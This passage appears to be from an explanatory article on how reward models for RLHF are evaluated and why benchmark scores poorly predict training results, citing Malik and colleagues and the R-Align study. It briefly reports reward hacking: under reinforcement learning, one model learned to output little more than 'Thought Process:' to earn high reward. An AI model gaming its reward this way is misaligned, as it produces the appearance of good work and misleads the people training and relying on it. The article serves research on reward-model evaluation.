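Choosing from more answers gives a generator more chances to produce one that fools the critic. Suppose that half of a generator's answers are right, 45% are wrong in ways the critic always recognises, and 5% contain a kind of error that the critic scores above everything else. On a benchmark built from single answers, the critic would catch 90% of the flawed ones and approve all the correct ones. In best-of-N, though, it picks a bad answer whenever the sample contains one of the 5%, which happens with probability

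1 − 0.95ᴺ.

That is 19% with four answers, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Real blind spots are usually less extreme, but the example shows why a rare error can matter more in practice than on a benchmark.

Reinforcement learning makes any error that earns a high reward more common. One model, for example, learned to output little more than "Thought Process:". A benchmark built before training can't include the errors that training will produce.

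### Training with a critic

Malik and colleagues trained the same model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting models on nine tasks. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced models that averaged about 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results in training because they started from a different model than the one being trained. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used to train the language model. The same reward models could still be good at choosing among Tulu's answers, so the mismatch matters mainly in training. Malik and colleagues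 recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model instead of using the reward model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models when used in training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two critics that score almost equally on three benchmarks but have very different effects in training. Both critics, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, compare two responses and explain their choice. Their accuracies were 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on a test of human preferences. The researchers used each critic to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B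 collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind the critics' choices. In their example, a user has just given a terrible presentation, and a critic correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A model trained with that critic could learn to use bullet points rather than to sympathize. They used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the critics' explanations with reference explanations. By this measure, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

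A stricter score counts a choice as correct only if the reason is also sound. Across the critics used for training, benchmark scores correlated with the trained models' performance at 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter score. This difference rests on very few critics, and one failed run accounts for much of it. For the six critics with full published results, which don't include RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the stricter score partly measures agreement with one model.

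Rewarding a critic only for correct choices can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct choices with unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. When Lai and colleagues also required sound reasons for the reward, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%. The model trained with the second critic had the best average, 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the model trained with the first and 53.9 before training.

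These gains were mostly on chat benchmarks graded by language models. All six critics left the trained model slightly or considerably worse on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A critic's ability to give sound reasons for preferring one chat response to another may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it can teach a model to reason.
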